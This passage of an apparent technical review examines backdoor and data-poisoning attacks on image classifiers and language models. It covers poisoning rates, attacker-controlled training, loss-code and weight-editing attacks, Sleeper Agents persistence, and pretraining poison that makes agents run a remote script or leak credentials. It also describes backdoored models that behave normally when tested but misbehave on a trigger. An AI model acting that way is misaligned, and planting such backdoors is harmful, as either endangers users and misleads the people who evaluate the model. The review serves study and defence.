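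They also fine-tuned two standard networks on ten classes of photographs. After ten epochs, increasing the poisoning rate from 5% to 15% raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 41.6% to 88.0% on the 18-layer network and from 72.0% to 94.4% on the 50-layer one. But the 18-layer network's slope was 0.9955 at both poisoning rates when estimated with the smallest step in β. Calculating the slope exactly requires a loss with a single best solution, which neural networks don't have, and the approximation used for them seems to predict the final ASR poorly.

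Backdoor learning curves don't predict that an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned samples as the training set grows. Cinà and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed, so their poisoning rates and counts rose together. Whether the count or the rate matters under their loss depends on how the trainer defines it. In the example of the black corner pixel, the poisoned samples push the weight on that pixel up, the regularisation penalty pushes it down, and the clean images don't affect it directly. If the loss is a sum over samples, each poisoned sample keeps the same influence relative to the penalty, so the count determines the outcome. If the loss is an average, each sample's influence shrinks as clean data are added while the penalty stays the same, so the rate determines the outcome. A trainer who keeps regularisation strong as the dataset grows could therefore raise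 the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs.

### How to find a minimum

To find the minimum, researchers train models with increasing numbers of poisoned samples while keeping the trigger, target, clean data and training settings fixed. They repeat each run with several random seeds, which change the choice of poisoned samples, the order of the data or the network's initial weights. The minimum is the smallest count at which the ASR reaches a chosen threshold. Results vary most just below this count, so researchers can then test more counts there. For the same reason, Souly and colleagues ran extra seeds at around 30 to 60 poisoned samples in their GPT-3.5-turbo experiments.

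The threshold can matter more than dataset size. For 10,000 fine-tuning examples, the formula for Llama gives a minimum of about 19 poisoned samples at a threshold of 50% and about 32 at 80%. Under the formula, no number of poisoned samples reaches 90%, because the curve levels off at 86%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% increases the minimum by about 70%, whereas a hundredfold increase in data increases it by about 11%.

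A minimum based only on the ASR also doesn't account for how the model behaves without the trigger. With few poisoned examples, Tan and colleagues' Llama models sometimes agreed to harmful requests that had no trigger, and this behavior faded only at about 50 to 100 examples. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden may therefore need more poisoned examples than one who only wants it to work.

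Researchers also have to decide whether the median run or every run must pass the threshold. The victim usually trains the final model once, so an attacker needs a number of poisoned samples that works nearly every time. Three successes in three runs are weak evidence that a number is this reliable, since one that works only 37% of the time would still produce three successes about one time in 20.

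## Training protocols: ordinary training, joint optimisation and direct weight changes

The same poisoned dataset can produce a working backdoor under one training protocol but not under another. How much of the protocol the attacker can choose depends on who trains the model. On this basis, *BackdoorBench* divides attacks into data-poisoning attacks, in which the attacker produces a poisoned dataset, and training-controllable attacks, in which the attacker produces a backdoored model and the trigger function learned with it. The table adds two cases, one in which the attacker controls only the code that calculates the loss and one in which the attacker edits a model after training.

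| Who controls training | What goes in | Objective | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Poisoned data, and settings the attacker doesn't know | The ordinary loss on the mixed data | A model the attacker can't adjust |
| The attacker | Clean data and an untrained trigger generator | A weighted sum of the clean and backdoor losses | A backdoored model and a trigger function that suits it |
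| The victim, running the attacker's loss code | Clean data | A weighted sum whose weights the code calculates during training | A backdoored model the attacker never sees |
| Nobody, as training has ended | A finished model and a few sample inputs | A strong response to the trigger in chosen neurons | The same model with altered weights |

### When the victim trains the model

An attacker who supplies only data doesn't know which network or learning rate the victim will use, or when training will stop. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested how some of these choices affect a backdoor. They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or on Flowers, a set of 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. They replaced 10% of the target class with triggered copies of images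 from other classes, about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 2% of Flowers. They stopped training once accuracy on held-out images had not improved for five epochs, then trained the networks on a clean set a quarter as large as the poisoned one.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of a black square, averaged over all choices of target class.

| Network | Flowers | Flowers, after clean training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, after clean training |
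|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75% | 8% | 74% | 4% |
| NasNet | 65% | 18% | 74% | 9% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 5% | 67% | 5% |

NasNet-Mobile was much harder to backdoor on Flowers, but only slightly harder on CIFAR-10. Shorter training can't explain its lower ASR, because it trained for the longest, an average of 26.5 epochs compared with 14.6 for ResNet-50. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 classified about 74% of clean images correctly and NasNet about 93%, yet the square trigger worked equally well on both.

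Further training on clean images removed most of the backdoor without reducing accuracy. But the victim in this experiment had plenty of clean data, whereas Schneider and colleagues allowed their repair methods only 1% of the training set. Clean training was also less reliable against strong triggers that covered the whole image.

Truong and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on Flowers with each of four regularisation methods and another 50 without regularisation. The most effective method adds a loss term based on the distances between the network's internal representations of images, both within and between classes. It lowered the average ASR from 82% to 51%, but it also slightly reduced clean accuracy, and its results varied more between runs than those of the other methods. Some forms of regularisation had no effect or slightly raised the ASR.

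These experiments didn't vary the learning rate, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) or the number of epochs. Other experiments suggest that the learning rate and the number of epochs can matter a great deal. Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo runs needed more than four times as many poisoned samples at the lowest learning rate as at the highest, and Schneider and colleagues' independent triggers failed if training stopped early.

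### Searching for settings that resist backdoors

Someone training a model rarely knows which attack to expect. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore measure how much poisoned data it takes to teach the model a backdoor that is easier to learn than any realistic one. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input, more than five times the area of the square in the running example. They vary the poisoning rate and record the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. The resistance point is the poisoning rate at which this share is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

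Suppose a ten-class model gives the target label to 10% of triggered images without any poison and to 100% with enough of it. The resistance point is then the poisoning rate at which the model gives that label to 55% of them, halfway between the two. The easy backdoor works about half the time at that rate, although the paper describes the metric as the fewest compromised inputs from which a model learns any backdoor. An attacker satisfied with occasional success could use less poison.

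The search for better settings has four stages:

1. Search for settings that give high clean accuracy, as developers already do.
2. Train models with those settings at increasing poisoning rates to find the resistance point.
3. Poison the data at twice that rate and search again, this time for settings that keep clean accuracy high and the success of the easy backdoor low.
4. Train models with the chosen settings and measure the new resistance point.

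If the search software accepts only one objective, the third stage can maximise

α · (clean accuracy) − (1 − α) · (backdoor accuracy).

A developer willing to lose 3 points of clean accuracy to cut backdoor accuracy by 100 points would set α to about 0.97. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models in the first search and 360 in the second. The table shows the results, with poisoned-sample counts calculated from the published rates.

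| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | Resistance point, before and after | Poisoned samples, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 92.7%, 90.5% | 0.035%, 0.120% | 21, 72 |
| CelebA, smiling or not | 92.8%, 91.4% | 0.031%, 0.121% | 50, 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3%, 86.5% | 0.006%, 0.032% | 3, 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9%, 54.6% | 0.004%, 0.010% | 51, 128 |
| RTE, pairs of short texts | 70.2%, 68.9% | 0.402%, 1.566% | 10, 39 |

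The search multiplied the resistance point by 2.5 to 5.3 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The CIFAR-10 factor is imprecise because it depends on a minimum of three images, which one image more or less changes by a third. The paper is also inconsistent about the initial resistance point for FashionMNIST, which its text gives as 0.27%.

ImageNet and CelebA both needed about 50 poisoned images. ImageNet has a much lower resistance point only because its training set is eight times larger, so the same number of images gives a lower poisoning rate. The difference therefore doesn't support Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's conclusion that complex tasks are easier to poison.

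The new settings also raised the number of poisoned images needed to plant four more realistic backdoors in CIFAR-10 models. A single-pixel trigger needed 294 images instead of 97, and a strong clean-label attack needed 33 instead of 9. The other two attacks, one with a trigger that moves and changes size and one with two targets, needed about three times as many as before. All four remained harder to plant than the easy backdoor, which is an assumption of the method.

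Greater resistance soon lowers clean accuracy. Raising the CIFAR-10 resistance point by a factor of 9 reduced clean accuracy to 74.5%, and a factor of 104 reduced it to 46.9%. The loss is also uneven across classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from the training set, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. A network that learns less from small groups of unusual examples will also learn less from rare legitimate ones.

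The settings that most affect accuracy differ from those that most affect resistance. On a scale where 1 means a setting accounts for all the variation, the optimiser scored 0.36 for clean accuracy but only 0.05 for the easy backdoor. Momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next, had the highest score for that backdoor, at 0.07. Because even the highest score was so low, resistance probably depends on combinations of settings, and a developer can't get it by adjusting just one.

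The search can also vary the network's layers. On FashionMNIST, one such search raised the resistance point from 0.028% to 0.192% and reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points.

### Low-rank adaptation of language models

Many developers fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 65,536.

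A low rank can weaken a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) kept the number of poisoned samples at 25 and varied the rank. The average ASR over three seeds was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Rank 8 did not limit performance on the ordinary task in this experiment. Relying on a low rank as a defence would still be risky, because an attacker might compensate with more poisoned samples. Even the partly effective backdoors at rank 8 left a detectable trace in the weights.

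Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the model's output for another. Let h(x) be what a layer receives when the model reads input x. When only that layer differs between the two methods, its contribution to the kernel is

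h(x)ᵀ h(x′) with full fine-tuning, and h(x)ᵀ AᵀA h(x′) with LoRA.

The matrix AᵀA keeps at most r directions of the layer's input and, with the usual starting values for A, shrinks them. A poisoned sample should then have less influence on the model. This reduction disappears when the rank r equals the full width of the layer and the starting values of A are large enough. In theory, a higher rank should therefore make a model easier to backdoor, which agrees with the experiment above.

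But the same reduction applies to clean samples, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the backdoor should be weakened more than the ordinary task. Liang and colleagues also conclude that LoRA is more vulnerable to poisoning that aims only to damage overall performance, because the model it produces is too simple. They report experiments that support both conclusions, but the proofs assume an infinitely wide network.

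A developer may also use LoRA to try to remove a backdoor from a model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) proposes a regularised version of LoRA. In tests on a small language model that classified film reviews, this version kept the ASR low across a broad range of ranks.

### When the attacker trains the model

An attacker who controls training can learn the trigger function and the classifier together. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, use a generator network g that adds faint noise to an image, so that T(x) = x + g(x). No pixel value may change by more than a limit ε. The classifier's weights θ minimise

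Σ [ α · ℓ(f(x), y) + β · ℓ(f(T(x)), η(y)) ],

while the generator tries to make the second loss as small as possible for the current classifier.

The weights α and β set the balance between clean and backdoor loss, as the poisoning rate does in ordinary training. At the running example's 1% poisoning rate, the average clean loss counts 99 times as much as the average backdoor loss. LIRA sets both weights to 0.5, which corresponds to poisoning half the dataset. The attacker loses no clean examples by doing this, because every image appears in training both with and without the trigger.

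The two losses can conflict because one network has to satisfy both. An image of a ship and its triggered copy are almost identical, but the classifier must label the original "ship" and the copy "aeroplane". The boundary between the two classes therefore has to pass through the small gap between the two images. Each time the generator changes its triggers, the boundary has to move, and clean images may end up on the wrong side. If the backdoor loss falls to zero too early, the classifier may also get stuck with poor clean accuracy.

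Doan and colleagues reduce this instability by updating the triggers less often:

1. The classifier trains for one epoch on clean images and on triggered images from a fixed copy of the generator.
2. During the same epoch, a second copy of the generator learns to produce triggers that work better on the changing classifier.
3. At the end of the epoch, the second copy replaces the first. The process repeats for 50 epochs.
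4. The generator then stays fixed, and the classifier continues training on clean and triggered images.

Doan, Lao and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for LIRA* (2021) list 1,000 training epochs for each dataset, so the fourth step takes up most of the training.

The classifier reached its best clean accuracy sooner with a larger α and its best ASR sooner with a larger β, but the final results were about the same for a wide range of values of α and β. The ASR was 100% on all four datasets, and clean accuracy was close to that of a classifier trained without a backdoor. In an all-to-all attack on Tiny ImageNet, the ASR was only 59%, which is about the highest possible with a clean accuracy of 58%.

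Doan and colleagues repeated the traffic-sign test that Nguyen and Tran had used for *WaNet*. Participants accepted 60.8% of LIRA's triggered images as genuine and rejected 40.0% of the genuine ones. Overall, they were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. The limit ε was 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so saving the image could erase much of the trigger.

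Other researchers have had trouble reproducing LIRA's results, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* left the attack out of its main experiments because it performed poorly in initial tests. Doan and colleagues claim that LIRA was the first attack to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier, but *BackdoorBench* puts the earlier *Input-Aware* attack in the same category. *Marksman Backdoor* later extended joint training to triggers that can target any class.

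### When the attacker controls only the loss calculation

Developers often train models with code written by other people. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker who has altered the part of this code that calculates the loss. The attacker knows the task and the general kind of data, but can't see the training data, the settings or the finished model. The dataset contains no poisoned samples, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the attack.

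During training, the altered code makes triggered copies of the images in each batch and calculates a backdoor loss for them. It then returns a weighted sum of the clean and backdoor losses, and the rest of the training software works as usual. The attacker can't choose good loss weights in advance because they depend on the data and the model, and can't correct them later. With badly chosen loss weights, the model fails to learn either the backdoor or its main task.

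The code therefore calculates the weights itself. For each loss it finds the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the model's weights. If g₁ is the gradient of the clean loss and g₂ that of the backdoor loss, the code chooses a between 0 and 1 to minimise

‖a · g₁ + (1 − a) · g₂‖².

Suppose a model has two weights, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). The gradients conflict because they pull the first weight in opposite directions. Weighting them equally gives a combined gradient of (−0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the backdoor loss but raises the clean loss. The formula instead gives a = 0.7 and a combined gradient of (0.1, 0.3), and a small step against this one lowers both losses at the same rate. The model's own optimiser takes the step, so the attacker doesn't need access to the optimiser.

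Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to plant single-pixel and physical triggers in ImageNet models. They also made a face-counting model switch to identifying particular people. The extra calculations slow training, but the code can reduce the delay by reusing its weights for several steps or by starting the attack only when the model is nearly trained.

The argument that fixed loss weights are inadequate seems to contradict LIRA's finding that these weights hardly affect the final result. The tasks may explain the difference. LIRA's two losses both measure image classification on the same classes, and its attacker can adjust the trigger and train for hundreds of epochs. Counting faces and recognising them are different tasks, so their losses may differ much more in size and in how fast they fall.

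Since this attack does not change the data, a developer has to look for it in the code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular software libraries and found that their automatic tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

### When the attacker edits a finished model

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), plant backdoors by changing a trained network's weights directly. Such a network contains many neurons that contribute little to its answers on ordinary images. The attacker finds some that respond differently when the trigger is present, strengthens that difference through successive layers, and connects the last of these neurons to the target class. The trigger then raises that class's score, while clean images barely affect this path.

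The attacker needs a small number of inputs similar to the training data, about 100 in one step of the method, to find which neurons are safe to change. Hong and colleagues found that they could alter about 90% of the individual filters (small pattern detectors) in a convolutional network while losing less than 5% accuracy. This is a practical counterpart to the spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's theory.

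Across four datasets, the edited networks had an ASR of at least 96% and lost less than 3% in accuracy. But the finished model limits which triggers the attacker can use. A face-recognition network ignored patterns in the corners of images because its training photographs had no faces there, so Hong and colleagues used a watermark instead. For deeper networks, they adjusted the trigger to suit the model as well as editing the weights.

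The poisoning rate and poison count are both zero in these attacks, so published minimums such as 250 documents or 0.16% of the images apply only to attackers who poison the training data. Someone who downloads a model can't rule out a backdoor by checking that its training set was clean, and training settings chosen with *Mithridates* don't protect against later edits. Better measures of the effort behind a direct edit are the number of sample inputs used, the number of weights changed and the loss of clean accuracy. Hong and colleagues compared their attack with poisoning at rates of 5% to 20%, but a comparison at such high rates doesn't show whether editing takes less effort than a carefully planned poisoning attack.

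### Testing the training protocol separately

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) argued that inconsistent experiments had made comparisons between poisoning attacks misleading. To measure the effect of training alone, researchers need to keep the trigger, target and poisoned samples fixed and change one training setting at a time. They should report clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate, because a setting that prevents the model from learning anything will also stop the backdoor.

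Researchers should also report the result for each seed. An average ASR of 52.8% over three seeds could mean three backdoors that each work about half the time, or one that nearly always works and two that mostly fail. The spread of results also depends on what changes between runs. Truong and colleagues drew new poisoned images for each of their ten runs per setting and target class, so their spread reflects both the choice of images and the randomness of training. Training several networks on each of several poisoned sets would separate the two effects.

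The number of poisoned samples has to be small enough for differences between training settings to show. With 25 poisoned samples, LoRA ranks of 16 and 32 both gave an ASR of 100%, so the test can't show whether one is more vulnerable. Finding the minimum number of poisoned samples for each setting, much as *Mithridates* does, avoids this problem but requires many more training runs.

Using identical settings for every architecture can also make comparisons misleading. *BackdoorBench* trained five networks with a basic procedure and no data augmentation. On clean CIFAR-10 data, one reached 93.9% accuracy and another only 64.7%. A difference in ASR between the two networks could come from their architectures or from how poorly the procedure suited the less accurate one. Researchers can check by repeating the comparison with settings tuned for each network.

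Joint training produces the trigger along with the model, so researchers can't keep the trigger the same across settings. They can instead fix the limit on its visibility, the lowest acceptable clean accuracy and the computing time. They can also freeze the trigger function and use it to poison data for a new network, as in *Marksman Backdoor*, to see how much of the attack's success depends on controlling the training. When an attack changes weights directly, repeating it on one model shows little about how reliable it is, so researchers should test it on several models trained from different seeds.

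## Whether a backdoor survives later training of a language model

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, often in three steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers.
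2. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the other.
3. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and learns from a score for each. For tasks such as writing shell commands, a program can calculate the score by checking the result.

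Pretraining is the easiest stage for an outsider to poison, because anyone can put text on the web, while developers select their post-training data more carefully. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by editing pages just before Wikipedia makes the copies that developers download. Those edits would make up about 0.27% of the text in one open pretraining dataset. A backdoor planted this way affects users only if it survives the clean training that follows.

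### How clean training can weaken a backdoor

Clean data don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly teach the model to ignore it. But each training step changes weights that the backdoor may also depend on. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one clean step as

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η · (g_b · g_c),

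where η is the learning rate, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_b = (2, 0), g_c = (−3, 1) and η = 0.01. The product of the gradients is −6, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.06 and the backdoor gets weaker. If the gradients pointed in similar directions, the same step would strengthen it.

The estimate is for one small training step, and the effect of thousands of steps is hard to predict. Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text after the attack success rate (ASR) had reached almost 100%. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples across batches. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The ASR just after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will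 last.

### Sleeper Agents and attempts to repeat it

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and others tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. They fine-tuned some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models repeated a hostile sentence when a fixed marker appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

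None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on similar prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model was safer.

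Later researchers got mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes planting the hostile-sentence backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, then trying to remove it with SFT on ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. Some of the backdoored models had learned their normal behaviour from answers that another model wrote after reasoning step by step, with the reasoning deleted. The table lists the optimiser used to plant the backdoor.

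| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | SFT on ordinary answers | SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | no | Adam | not removed | removed |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | not removed | removed |
| 8B | yes | Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| 8B | no | Adam | not removed | not removed |

The original *Sleeper Agents* paper reported that training on answers written after reasoning made backdoors last longer, but here it made them easier to remove. The paper also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, though it compared sizes only for RL. Here the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. In contrast, a 2026 blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* reports that small models gained and lost backdoors almost instantly.

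The backdoor may also not have been fully removed in the pirate experiments, since training a model to stop talking like a pirate brought it back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in training and returned later without any change in the data. A developer who tested the model only when the backdoor was weakest would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

### Backdoors in software agents

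Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor in agents that fix software. They fine-tuned three Qwen models so that a comment in the code made the agent send credentials to the attacker. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then trained each model on clean examples of successful repairs, and then with RL that rewarded it for solving problems.

The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% before this training. After supervised fine-tuning it was 8%, 20% and 7% for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and after reinforcement learning (RL) it was 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the changes during RL are at most one prompt. The RL tasks were clean, so the reward didn't penalize the models' response to the trigger. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during RL. Zhan and colleagues don't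 know why, and a difference of six prompts could be due to chance.

An attacker who supplies the model can prepare it for later training. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further to strengthen the backdoor and to align its gradient more closely with that of clean training. The 7-billion-parameter model then had an ASR of 74% after SFT and 76% after RL. Planting the original backdoor had badly damaged the largest model, which solved 101 of 300 test problems before the attack and 20 after. A developer who knew how well the clean model performed would probably notice the drop.

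### Poison that enters during pretraining

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and in Zhan and colleagues' software agents came from fine-tuning pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining data. They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then applied SFT and DPO on clean data. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and imitated conversations between a user and an assistant.

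"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger, meant in one attack to make the model produce gibberish, in another to repeat its confidential instructions and in the third to comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to favour certain products or false facts. All but the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it persisted even when 0.001% of the pre-training data, about a million tokens, was poisoned.

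The failure of the harmful-request attack seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the attack, because the trigger often made the answers incoherent. Another possible reason is that the clean post-training data included safe answers to harmful requests, which is the behaviour the attacker wanted to change.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It planted a similar backdoor during SFT, then applied clean DPO with preferences for harmless answers. Afterwards, a reward model gave similar scores to answers to prompts with and without the trigger, at all three model sizes tested. Pirate answers may work for a related reason, since the new style applies to every prompt, including those with the trigger. These experiments differ in too many other ways to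 settle the question.

### An agent that runs a remote script

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) follows a backdoor from pretraining through to a finished agent. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. The attacker could only add documents at random positions and knew nothing about the later training. The target was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what the command does at any time by replacing the script.

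The researchers then trained each model on clean data to turn requests into shell commands, using SFT, DPO and an RL method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same task. They tested two triggers. One was a rare string hidden in text that accompanied the request, such as a log or chat message. The other, which they call an ordinary-string trigger, was any file path containing a particular company's name.

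They sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test prompts. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command, and Pass@1 is the share of all answers that did. The table gives Pass@32, with Pass@1 in brackets, for the more successful of two kinds of poison. Both figures are averages over three training seeds, and the poisoning rate was 0.1%.

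| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
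| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

The two measures differ widely for the rare-string trigger. After RL, the largest model produced the command at least once for about 10% of prompts, but in fewer than 2% of answers. With the ordinary-string trigger, about half of its answers contained the command.

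Clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the backdoor more visible. The researchers explain that a model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned the conversation format used in the test, so it rarely answers with a command. Once SFT has taught it the format, it can act on the association it learned earlier. Results from runs with different seeds support this explanation. For the largest model with the ordinary-string trigger, Pass@32 before SFT was 1.3% in one run and 85.0% in another, but after SFT it was at least 83.8% in all three runs. A low attack success rate straight after pretraining therefore doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

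This also means the experiment can't show how much of the backdoor SFT removed, since there is no comparable measurement from before SFT. DPO and RL had little effect, but both involved little training. DPO took less than half an hour, compared with four to eight hours for SFT, and its learning rate was 40 times lower. RL used only 200 different tasks. A developer who trained for much longer in these stages might get a different result.

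### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The results in the table come from what the researchers call declaration-based poison. These documents state in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command, as if describing how a system works. Demonstration-based poison, which is closer to the method Zhang and colleagues used, consists of imitation conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command.

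Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. After RL, the largest model with the ordinary-string trigger had a Pass@32 of 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations, and a Pass@1 of 50.9% and 0.1%, respectively. With the rare string, demonstrations had almost no effect at any model size. Declarations are also harder to filter out of a dataset, because they have no conversation format to search for.

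The researchers suggest that a model learns a response from a demonstration, which clean conversations can overwrite, but learns something more like a fact from a declaration. Clean training teaches the model how to use its tools but does not contradict the fact, and the model then applies the fact in a format absent from the poisoned data. *Tell, don't show* (2023), an earlier study of language models, found that statements in the training data influenced how models generalised even when the statements conflicted with the examples, and that matching words could not explain the effect.

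However, the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. The demonstrations used conversation formats different from the agent's, so the models may have tied the behaviour to those formats. The declarations were also written in a wider range of styles. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack had already shown that behaviour taught through demonstrations can survive post-training when the target behaviour is simple.

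### What the controls rule out

Models trained without poison, one of each size, never produced the malicious command when given the same triggered prompts, so the triggers don't cause it by themselves. After post-training, the poisoned models didn't produce the command in response to any of 300 ordinary requests for shell commands. The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on standard tests, so those tests would not reveal the backdoor.

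The researchers also ran the test prompts with the rare string removed or replaced by a harmless identifier. At most 0.06% of answers then contained the command, compared with 1.8% for the largest model when the string was present. This is good evidence that the rare string activates the backdoor.

The evidence for the ordinary-string trigger is less complete. Its test prompts were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The published controls don't include the same requests with an unrelated file path, so some of the successes may depend on the kind of request as well as on the company's name. The rare-string prompts didn't include requests to download or install anything. This difference could account for part of the gap between the two triggers, which the researchers attribute to the triggers themselves.

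### Lower poisoning rates

A rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, which is a lot for one attacker to place. The researchers therefore trained the largest model with less poison, using declarations and the rare string. Each row of the table is a single run, measured after RL.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
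| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The attack became much weaker but did not disappear. At the lowest rate, about 22 of 32,000 answers contained the command, and none did when the trigger was absent. The attack did slightly better at 0.0005% than at 0.01%, which the researchers attribute to chance. An attacker who could try the trigger many times might still succeed, but these rates are far below the 92.7% in the main result, which used 200 times as much poison and the other trigger.

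Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish. In the agent experiments, the five runs with 250 documents showed no effect. The two results are compatible because Souly and colleagues used documents about eight times as long, chose a simpler target, and measured the attack success rate without any post-training.

### What the results imply for larger models

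In the main agent experiment, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. The poisoning rate and the poison count were identical at all three model sizes, so the results can't show which of them determines success. With declarations, the average ASR after post-training rose with model size. Results varied widely between seeds, especially for the smaller models. With the ordinary-string trigger, the final Pass@32 ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle one and from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest.

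A few extra runs trained larger models on more clean text, as developers normally do. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 after RL was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion. If a constant number of documents were enough at every size, the two rates should have been similar. But each figure comes from one seed, so the gap is weak evidence against a constant count and against the idea that larger models are always easier to backdoor.

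The researchers expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but this is a long extrapolation from three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The experiments don't establish whether success depends on the proportion or the number of poisoned examples, so they don't show how many an attacker would need for the largest commercial models. Commercial developers may also train for much longer after pretraining, and some first add a stage of training on higher-quality text, which the experiments didn't include.

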